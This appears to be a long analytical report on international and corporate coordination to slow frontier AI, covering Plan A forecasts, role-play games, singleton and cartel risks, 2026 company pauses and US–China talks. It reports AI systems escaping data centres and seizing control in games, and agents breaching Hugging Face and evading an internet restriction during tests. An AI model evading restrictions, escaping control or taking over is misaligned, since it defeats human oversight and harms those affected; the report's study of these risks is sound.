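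Estimates of Plan A's failure rate may agree less than they appear to. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo informally cites roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under the plan, while the authors' written estimates imply a 19 to 30 percent chance of takeover. Both figures come from the same small group. They may differ because some takeovers would fall short of total catastrophe, or because Kokotajlo had a better implementation in mind.

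### What happened in the role-playing games

The AI Futures Project also has some evidence from about 100 role-playing exercises. Players play governments, companies and AI systems, and do what they think those actors would really do. Most games begin a few months before companies automate AI research and cover about a year in six or seven turns.

In these games, the United States and China usually race, and by the end superintelligent AI could easily take over if it were misaligned. The person playing the AI decides whether it is. Presidents sometimes reverse course after a shock, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but usually too late. In one game, AI systems at several companies warned that they might not be able to align the next generation and recommended a pause. The players running the companies refused because they were afraid of losing.

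Three or four games ended in the same strange position. A rogue AI had frightened most of the world's governments into agreeing to shut down AI and restart it slowly. The rogue AI was hiding on ordinary computers, and a secret American or Chinese project was continuing with a few smuggled chips. Time ran out before anyone could see who would win.

About ten games began with the United States and China informally committed to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these went much better on average, though some ended badly. In roughly two of them, governments restricted compute without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AI systems, so alignment research made little progress in several years. Then a new administration removed the limits, development sped up, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, alignment succeeded, but the American president became a dictator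 and divided the world with China's leader.

The failures suggest that a slowdown helps only if researchers can use the time. Kokotajlo had argued for total research transparency, while some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, and these two games support his view. The overall success rate is much less informative. If three of ten games failed, the underlying failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, and that range assumes the games were a random sample of possible futures, which they were not. The AI Futures Project ran them and chose where they started, and players who know they are testing a cooperative plan may cooperate more than real governments would.

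### The lack of independent estimates

No independent survey or forecasting tournament appears to have published comparable estimates of the probability of a good outcome with and without an agreement. The Metaculus forecasts and the 2023 survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier are about when powerful AI will arrive, not how much a treaty would change what follows.

The closest outside comparison, a study by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher described in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, gives no probabilities. Barnett and Scher consider four scenarios and set out what each would need to end well. They favour building the ability to switch off dangerous AI development and then halting it. As the article interprets them, they think this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways to succeed. Counting conditions is a useful check on wishful thinking, but one very unlikely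 condition can be a greater obstacle than five likely ones. If conditions are independent, two with a 30 percent chance each will both be met 9 percent of the time, while five with a 90 percent chance each will all be met 59 percent of the time.

Lifland and his colleagues therefore supply nearly all the numbers, and they designed the plan that comes out best, though they think it will probably never happen and could easily fail. They worked together on the same scenario, so their five similar answers are not five independent pieces of evidence. Andy Masley, an early reviewer, lists the scenario's assumptions, which include extremely rapid progress, alignment that is very difficult at present, and AI that readily replaces human labour. He has no firm view on any of them. Lifland's estimates are meant to cover worse implementations than the one in the story, but people who have written a detailed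 account of a plan succeeding may find its success easier to imagine than an outsider would.

Independent forecasts would help, but asking only how likely a great future is with an agreement and how likely it is without one could exaggerate the agreement's effect. Suppose leaders are equally likely to be careful or careless, and the chance of a great future is 40 percent under careful leaders and 10 percent under careless ones, whether or not they sign an agreement. Careful leaders sign one 20 percent of the time, and careless leaders 5 percent. A perfectly accurate forecaster would then give a 34 percent chance of a great future if there is an agreement and about 24 percent if there isn't. The agreement has no effect in this example, and the ten-point difference arises only because careful leaders are more likely to sign.

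The same problem could affect Lifland's comparison if he pictured wiser governments under Plan A than under Plan D. A better survey would describe a single situation in early 2029, specifying the leaders, recent accidents and the American lead, and ask forecasters what would follow if negotiations narrowly succeeded and what would follow if they narrowly failed. It would also define "a great future" and ask separately about takeover, war and dictatorship.

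## Can coordination itself lead to a bad future?

Lifland's estimates imply a 30 percent chance that, under Plan A, people avoid a misaligned takeover but still miss a great future. Some of those futures could come from the agreement itself, because whoever can stop a race between superpowers has a great deal of power and might keep it after the race is over.

The essay *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* describes two opposite ways humanity could lose its ability to steer its future. A misaligned AI or a small group of people could take control by getting far enough ahead to impose its will on everyone else. Competition could also lead people to give up whatever slows them down until nobody is steering, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The essay treats both dangers as serious and the balance between them as delicate.

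The obvious remedy for each danger tends to make the other worse. Having fewer competitors weakens competition but leaves power in fewer hands. Spreading AI among many owners makes capture harder, but each owner then has more rivals to keep up with.

### Merging companies to end a race

Some proposals would end the race between Western AI companies by merging them into a single project. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American president does something close to this. The move restores the US lead over China, but a small committee ends up controlling the most capable AI.

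Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the trade-off in combining Western AGI development into one project. A single project would have no Western rival to beat, but the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also helps safety, since companies have reason to expose faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

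Pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, the project might also be hard to stop at the crucial moment.

The clearest effect of merging rival AI companies into one project would be to concentrate power. Rivals employ people with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and without them someone could more easily give an AI a secret loyalty to one person. A monopoly also has little need to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI than if several companies were competing for customers. A government could require the project to license its models and stay out of politics, but it could later drop those rules more easily than companies that must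 compete to survive could stop competing.

Forethought concludes that the overall effect of merging is very unclear, but its best guess is slightly against it because of the danger of concentrated power. To illustrate the uncertainty with invented numbers, suppose a merger reduces the risk of misaligned takeover from 30 to 25 percent but raises the risk of permanent dictatorship, if there is no takeover, from 5 to 12 percent. The chance of avoiding both is 66 percent with the merger and 66.5 percent without it. Nobody can estimate either risk precisely enough to settle a difference that small.

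### Control by one

A merger of Western companies would still leave China as a rival. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what happens when no rivals are left. He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Even a moral code could be one, if its followers treated each other so favourably that everyone else found it worthwhile to join.

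All singletons can solve global coordination problems, including arms races. A singleton could contain many societies with different aims, as a liberal state contains many kinds of people. The main drawback is that nothing outside a bad singleton can correct it. When a single country adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and better-run neighbours give reformers an example to follow. People harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet", according to a Cato Institute essay. Bostrom adds that surveillance and other security technology might make a singleton permanent. He thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

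Bostrom later described a situation in which the world might need such control anyway. His vulnerable world hypothesis compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that, by default, devastates the civilisation that discovers it. One example would be an easy way to destroy a city with common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use it, the police would have to stop nearly all of about 8,000 people worldwide. Other black balls would reward states for striking first, and only an institution able to restrain states would help then.

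Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the feeds for suspicious behaviour. If the tags cost \$140 per person per year, the whole system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He doesn't recommend building it, and he leaves open whether the protection would be worth the danger of oppression. But he points out that such a system would take years to build, while governments might need it within days of a discovery. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to build the means of control before there is clear evidence that the world needs them.

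The economist Bryan Caplan fears that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could bring about a greater one, a lasting totalitarian state. On Econlib (2008), he puts the probability at 5 percent that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admits that this is guesswork. He argues on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state with rivals has to expose its future leaders to the outside world to avoid falling behind, and what they see there weakens their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders isolated.

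His theory rests on a small number of regimes, but AI makes it more troubling. A ruler could leave power to an AI that never dies and never loses faith. This would be an extreme case of lock-in, meaning that some feature of the world is very likely to persist for a very long time.

Conquest may be an unlikely way to create a singleton. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. By his argument, even a rich and technologically superior state could not safely invade such a power. If he is right, a singleton is more likely to result from an agreement, which makes the terms of that agreement more important.

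### Coordination among many

An agreement among many parties differs from a singleton because the parties can still refuse. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, and either superpower can leave if it accepts the consequences. This arrangement is not a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because nobody can prevent every threat to it.

The plan's final stage comes much closer. Once AI has the final say over nuclear weapons and people can't shut it all down, they can no longer refuse. An agreement can therefore turn from coordination into control without anyone breaking it. The important moment is when the parties lose the ability to leave, which may be long after they sign.

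### What a successful slowdown would cost

Even an agreement that nobody abused would do harm, most directly because people would die while waiting for cures. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ordinary ageing and disease. Some people warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

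In Bostrom's simplest model, developing superintelligence can be worth a chance of catastrophe as high as 97 percent. Suppose you have 40 years left to live, and superintelligence would either kill you now or give you another 1,400 years. A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 you would give up. Bostrom doesn't present this as an acceptable risk. The model ignores who would bear the harm, and it counts a person's thousandth year as worth as much as their next one. In his more complicated models, which account for such things, high risks are often still worth taking. Many of these models favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes him calling this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

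These results count only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says at the start that it sets aside how to minimise the risk of extinction, and that a complete judgement would have to include other factors. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, so anyone who cares about those generations should accept a longer delay. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

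A slowdown can be worthwhile even for people alive today. About 60 million people die each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, delaying it from 2031 to 2040 would mean about 540 million more deaths, or nearly 7 percent of the world's population. Counting only lives, the delay is worth it if it reduces the chance that everyone dies by more than 7 percentage points. Lifland thinks Plan A would reduce the chance of misaligned takeover by 47 points compared with a race and by 27 points compared with domestic regulation. If only a quarter of takeovers killed everyone, Plan A would still be clearly better than a race but only about as good as regulation.

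This probably overstates the harm from waiting. Superintelligence would need time to develop and distribute treatments, and Plan A's expert-level AI would find many of them in the 2030s. An indefinite halt, such as Plan S, would delay cures and growth much more.

Waiting also prolongs exposure to pandemics and nuclear war, which worries Alexander. If the two together carried a 0.3 percent annual risk of catastrophe that superintelligence would eliminate, nine years of waiting would add almost 3 percentage points of risk. But a race could increase the risk of war, so a slower path might be safer overall, even during the wait.

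A slowdown could also turn into a cartel. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe recommend an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. They argue that ordinary arms control is a poor fit for AI because military and civilian systems look so similar that inspectors would have to examine both sides' military and commercial secrets. The cartel would instead enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military AI recognisable. Companies would join because members could charge governments more and outsiders might lose access to valuable markets.

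Those incentives make the proposal more practical, but they also give members a reason to keep newcomers out. A safety test that only the largest companies can afford would protect their profits, whether or not it made anyone safer. Countries outside the cartel could suffer in the same way. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* suggests that inequality may be tolerable when everyone is growing quickly. If all resources double every year, someone who starts with half as much as a neighbour is only a year behind. This argument assumes that outsiders can grow at the same rate, which a cartel could prevent.

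Surveillance is a smaller problem as long as dangerous AI requires enormous data centres, because inspectors can watch a few thousand buildings and leave most people alone. Plan A aims to finish its most dangerous work before better chips and algorithms make it necessary to inspect smaller machines. An indefinite agreement would have to limit those improvements too, or policing would become increasingly intrusive.

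A well-designed agreement can do a lot to limit surveillance and prevent a cartel. For example, governments could inspect only large sites and let any company that passes a public test enter the market. An agreement can also reduce the harm from delayed cures, mainly by allowing medical uses of existing AI, but any real slowdown in AI research will postpone some discoveries.

### Making the world harder to hurt

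Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rely less on control. His programme, "d/acc", favours faster development of technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge. Examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and better ways to check information. He argues that small communities can govern themselves without a powerful protector where defence is easy. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent.

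This approach has an advantage over a treaty, because a city can filter the air in its schools without China's agreement. It also makes capture harder, since a would-be ruler has to overcome many well-defended groups. But nobody knows whether advanced AI will favour defence. Secure software would do little against a new kind of weapon, and better defences do not stop companies from replacing workers with AI. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* has the same weakness, because it relies on a guess that the world favours defence. It also says that its cooperative coalitions would fail against an actor with a decisive advantage.

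Buterin doesn't rule out coordination in an emergency. In an essay from January 2025, he suggested that governments might prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need fresh approval every week from several international bodies, which could let all of the chips run or none of them. This all-or-none rule is a useful safeguard because it would prevent officials from secretly favouring one owner over another.

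In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. If AI spreads as slowly as they expect, institutions will have time to respond. Defenders can often stop harm at the point where it would occur. For instance, an email provider can block fraudulent messages no matter which AI wrote them. Restricting powerful AI to a few licensed developers would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. It would also create single points of failure, since a fault in one widely used model could affect everyone who depended on it.

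If they are right about the pace of change, a strict slowdown would give up large benefits to avoid a danger that ordinary policy could handle. Most of their measures would be worth having even if they are wrong. But resilience depends on being able to recover, so it helps least against misaligned takeover or permanent dictatorship, which could not be undone. Their strongest objection to an agreement is that it would concentrate power to prevent a danger that might not exist. Governments could partly answer this objection by developing inspection methods now and waiting for clearer evidence before imposing limits, though Bostrom's point about short warnings also applies to that delay.

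### Would moving faster be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps objects to the slowdown itself. In her chapter in the Perry World House collection, she argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states know something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She starts from what Robert Jervis and others call the security dilemma, in which rivals arm themselves because they mistake each other's precautions for preparations to attack. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

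AI makes the dilemma worse because outsiders can't count algorithms as they count missiles. Kreps therefore thinks that getting through the ambiguous period quickly would leave less time for a fatal mistake. AGI might then help leaders avoid war, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or predicting the economic damage from sanctions. She imagines governments and companies building their own simulations with shared methods, so that both sides would at least expect similar outcomes.

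Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, replies in the same collection that speed makes companies careless. He observes that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes the change partly to better testing procedures and partly to competition. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if a rival does so. This is evidence that competition affects how cautious companies are, though it doesn't show how much danger has resulted.

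The two also have very different timelines. Kreps assumes AGI is 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Acceleration could be useful if it shortens a long, tense wait, but if AGI is only a few years away, there is less waiting to avoid and less time to prepare.

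Whether speed helps depends on how it affects the annual risk. Suppose the ambiguous period lasts 20 years, with a 1 percent chance of a disastrous crisis each year. The total risk is then about 18 percent. Shortening the period to 10 years reduces the total to about 10 percent if the annual risk stays the same. If haste doubles the annual risk to 2 percent, the total is still about 18 percent.

Kreps also assumes moderate transparency, with rivals able to observe each other's test results and use of computing power. She concedes that a state that opens up alone could be at a disadvantage and that some governments may prefer secrecy, so achieving this transparency would require coordination. A slower programme could also be transparent, so her argument supports reducing secrecy more than it supports increasing speed.

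### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Supporters of coordination propose to guard against capture by spreading power among many parties, keeping decisions reversible, making research methods public, and setting agreements to expire. These aims are sensible, but the evidence for them varies.

The case for reversibility rests almost entirely on reasoning. Plan A's scheme for destroying data centres has never had a real test, and it is better suited to stopping a renewed race than to removing a dictator. A government could give up its newest data centres but keep its police, surveillance records and enough AI to run them. Protection against capture would require political means of reversal, such as elections and courts that the agreement can't suspend.

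Public methods have slightly more support, since openness seemed to help alignment research in two of the AI Futures Project's games. The case that openness also prevents capture is less direct. Outside experts might spot a secret loyalty in published training records, but only if they know what to look for and someone has the power to act on their findings.

The case for having many parties rests on political history as well as theory. Bostrom and Caplan both note that rival states have given people somewhere to go and examples to copy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) applies this to the possibility that the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it is effectively a world government. It tentatively prefers a project run by several democracies, because the others could oppose any member that became authoritarian. It also suggests fixing each country's voting weight in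 advance, since a country might otherwise gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens.

The international project would not include every country. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of respondents said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. Opinions about government at home are weak evidence of how a country would behave in an international project. Excluding countries makes them more likely to steal the technology or attack, so Forethought proposes offering them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

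The number of parties matters less than their independence. In the AI Futures Project game where an American dictator divided the world with China's leader, having two great powers did not protect anyone else. An international project could have a similar problem. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit comes from giving one project a monopoly on AGI while preventing its leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The monopoly removes outside competitors, so preventing a dictatorship would then depend on the members' ability to restrain one another. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favours such a project, but without much confidence, partly because the project could concentrate power and make worse decisions than well-regulated companies.

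Expiry dates have the best single precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how the United States and other countries set up a satellite communications system under interim terms. The United States had 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed a supermajority, and the members promised to renegotiate later. Talks began in 1969, and permanent agreements replaced the interim ones in 1973. A dominant country can therefore accept a temporary advantage and keep its promise to renegotiate it.

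Intelsat, however, had no army and could not stop its members from building alternatives. It later faced competition from national satellites, regional systems and fibre-optic cables. An AGI project that controlled the only superintelligence could ignore its expiry date unless other members still had some way to stop it. A slowdown with a fixed end also gives companies a reason to stockpile chips and start racing as soon as it ends. It would be safer to let the temporary powers expire but keep basic safety limits in force until the parties agree on new ones, though a country that benefited from those limits might then refuse to renegotiate.

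## How much coordination has there been so far?

By early December 2026, rivals in AI development had not made an agreement strong enough to need safeguards against abuse. AI companies had paused some of their work, their executives had asked for laws to slow them down, and the United States and China had begun to talk, but none of this legally required anyone to develop AI more slowly.

Each episode can be judged by who is bound, what they must do, who can check that they do it, and what happens if they don't. Where the parties announced no penalty, the last column gives the likely consequence.

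| Episode in 2026 | Who is bound | What they must do | Who can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, dropped in February | Anthropic | Stop if its safeguards are inadequate | Mainly Anthropic | Damage to its reputation |
| Employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nobody | Nothing | Not applicable | Nothing |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | OpenAI, by its own choice | Whatever OpenAI decides | OpenAI | Nothing |
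| Anthropic's pauses, August and November | Anthropic, by its own choice | Whatever Anthropic decides | Anthropic | Nothing |
| Promise of embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Let outside experts work inside the company | The evaluators | Damage to their reputations |
| White House accord, September | Six companies, voluntarily | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | Auditors the companies hire, and their own boards | No legal penalty |
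| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Both governments, politically | Hold talks and report serious AI incidents | Neither, unless an incident becomes visible | Diplomatic friction |
| Understanding on military AI, November | Both governments, by the American account | Keep people involved in major military decisions | Nobody | Diplomatic friction |

### Pauses that each company chose alone

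In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise it had made in 2023 to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. *The end of voluntary pauses*, published by Transformer, reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise applied whatever rivals did, which made it hard to keep in a close race. A promise designed for coordination would have committed Anthropic to pause if its rivals did, regardless of who was ahead.

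The summer's pauses followed accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, an OpenAI agent got round a restriction on internet access during training. In response, OpenAI halted other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

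These pauses overlapped, but neither company is known to have made its pause depend on the other's, so they don't count as coordination. Each company could also decide for itself when to resume.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic postponed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards before training its next generation of models. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on security was unsatisfactory.

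Anthropic announced the six-week pause only 11 days after listing its shares on the Nasdaq, so having new shareholders did not prevent it from accepting a delay. Six weeks is slightly more than the month that Kokotajlo's audience expected a leading company to give up for safety. But smaller research projects continued during the pause, and Amodei admitted that they would recover some of the lost time.

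### When companies responded to each other

In July, employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The employees could pressure their companies but could not commit them to anything. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, had more effect because the head of a company wrote it. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

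Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with an employee's level of access and check whether it follows its safety rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, the news agency ANI reported. This is the clearest case of coordination between companies in 2026, since one changed its policy in response to the other. The commitments cover observation rather than the speed of AI development, but observation could provide the reassurance that others will cooperate, which a stag hunt requires, if the evaluators can report what they see to people outside the company.

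The laboratories had also been privately discussing a joint safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that any of the companies could slow down at any time, but that domestic and foreign competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump hinder a joint slowdown. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also break competition law, which gives the companies another reason to want the government involved.

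On 30 November the companies asked for that more directly. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, describes a second essay in which Amodei proposed that American law require audits, risk assessments and embedded evaluators. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and let the government block training or releases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

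David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules while firms that make many small custom models can't. This is a reasonable objection to auditing every model but a much weaker one to the waiting period, which could apply only to the largest developers and cost start-ups nothing. According to the article, there were no new laws and no real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

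### What governments have agreed to

Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. Each company implements its own safety controls and submits them to internal and outside reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). Trump described the accord as morally binding. When it was signed, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

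CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. At the meeting, they agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have independent board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

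Deadlines make the accord easier to judge, because outsiders can ask each company in January who its auditor is. They will find it harder to tell how strict the auditor is, since the company hires it and sets the controls it examines. None of the announced commitments requires a company to train or release models more slowly. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), Trump set up the task force to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in superintelligence, so the officials who oversee the companies' restraint are also supposed to help them stay ahead.

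The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

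It is unclear whether officials held the round planned for November. Trump and Xi discussed AI at an hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but news reports of the summit don't describe a separate session of the dialogue. The two governments had still not settled the details of the incident channel that day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. If the channel works, it will carry reports of accidents, which rivals can share more safely than reports of progress.

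Bessent said that the presidents had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting to keep people involved in all military decisions that AI makes and not to let it act autonomously in major military actions. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the more general Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

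Much depends on what counts as a major action and how involved the person has to be. For example, an officer who approves a thousand machine-selected targets in an hour is involved in some sense. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the United States had announced a new command for autonomous warfare only weeks earlier, and that two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgement in the armed forces had not passed.

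Bessent also said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the summit, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Trump told the summit that he opposed "globalist" regulation of AI, then told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. These statements are compatible if he would accept a deal between two countries but not a worldwide one. The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

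### The case for starting small

Rivals also don't know what the others would do in an emergency. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) discusses the safety policies of leading developers, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mengesha credits the policies with clear internal triggers, such as a test result that requires stronger safeguards, and with naming who makes the decision. But they concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about how companies, governments and the operators of essential services would respond together if prevention failed.

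For example, the policies have no explicit trigger or procedure for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself, and companies have no way of knowing how others would react. The Hugging Face attack shows why this matters. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report.

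Mengesha argues a case rather than systematically counting what every policy contains. Mengesha also relies on Anthropic's 2023 policy when crediting companies with firm commitments to halt, and so doesn't account for the change of February 2026. That change makes the gap larger, because a rival can no longer count on even Anthropic to pause.

He proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would keep a list of possible emergencies, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Reviewers would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger occurred.

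Mengesha supports this with experiments on climate cooperation. When players didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, they stopped investing enough to avoid it, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Each expected the others to hold back. Filed plans would reduce that doubt but would not reveal the threshold, and they would help most in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the bond would have to be large enough to remove the temptation to go fast.

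Mengesha considers a global system unrealistic for now, because it would need shared views of the danger, uniform standards and binding enforcement among states that distrust one another. He would begin with national registries, agreements between friendly countries such as the United States and Britain, or groups of companies. These could join up later if they used compatible procedures. A minimal version needs a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

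Mengesha argues that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions learn by practising. This is persuasive if the small arrangement leads to a larger one, but the arrangement might instead convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem. Mengesha also warns that companies could file impressive plans they do not intend to carry out.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that the United States regulate its own companies first, which also avoids waiting for a global agreement. The proposal asks for much more than Mengesha, who wants organisations to prepare for failures, because it would have the law limit how fast companies can create the danger. One of its options is a nine-month wait between creating a model and using it to build the next. Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, has endorsed a similar wait of 60 to 90 days.

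The two approaches would work well together. A law could require developers both to wait and to file emergency plans, and a foreign government could then see what American companies had promised and what they were legally required to do. But this would not yet be coordination between states, because no Chinese commitment depends on an American limit.

### How long earlier agreements lasted

Arms control between the United States and Russia is the closest precedent for a deal between two rival powers. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons and let each side inspect the other's bases. It took effect in 1994 and lasted its full 15 years. New START replaced it in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation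 in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor ready.

Arms control treaties such as New START show that enemies can inspect each other's most important weapons for many years. New START's inspections lasted about nine years, slightly less than Plan A's slowdown would need. The treaties also support Kokotajlo's worry that a war over Taiwan could end an AI deal for reasons unrelated to AI.

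An AI treaty would differ from START in how much a country could gain by cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union each had so many warheads that a few hidden ones would hardly have mattered, whereas a hidden AI project could become more dangerous as its methods improved. Warheads also have no commercial use, so the nuclear treaties did not require any company to give up profits. And the two governments signed START after decades of living with nuclear weapons, while an AI treaty would have to come before anyone had built superintelligence.

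The 2015 Iran nuclear deal resembles an AI agreement in a different way, because it tried to allow civilian use of a technology while preventing military use. Iran limited its enrichment of uranium and admitted inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. In 2018 the United States withdrew, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, compared with the agreed limit of 3.67 percent.

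Good inspections were therefore not enough to save the deal. President Obama had never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, so his successor could leave without asking Congress. Friedman sees the same weakness in Plan A. The deal's other members could restore United Nations sanctions against Iran, and did in 2025, but they had no comparable way to punish the United States for leaving. Under an AI deal, by contrast, both powers would have to accept limits, and each could respond to the other's withdrawal by resuming its own development. That threat might deter a breach, but carrying it out would restart the race.

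The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the most encouraging example. About two dozen countries signed it in 1987, and at first it required them only to halve their use of certain chemicals by the end of the century. Members soon strengthened this to a complete phase-out. Every UN member has now joined, and the world has eliminated about 99 percent of the controlled substances. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to switch to alternatives.

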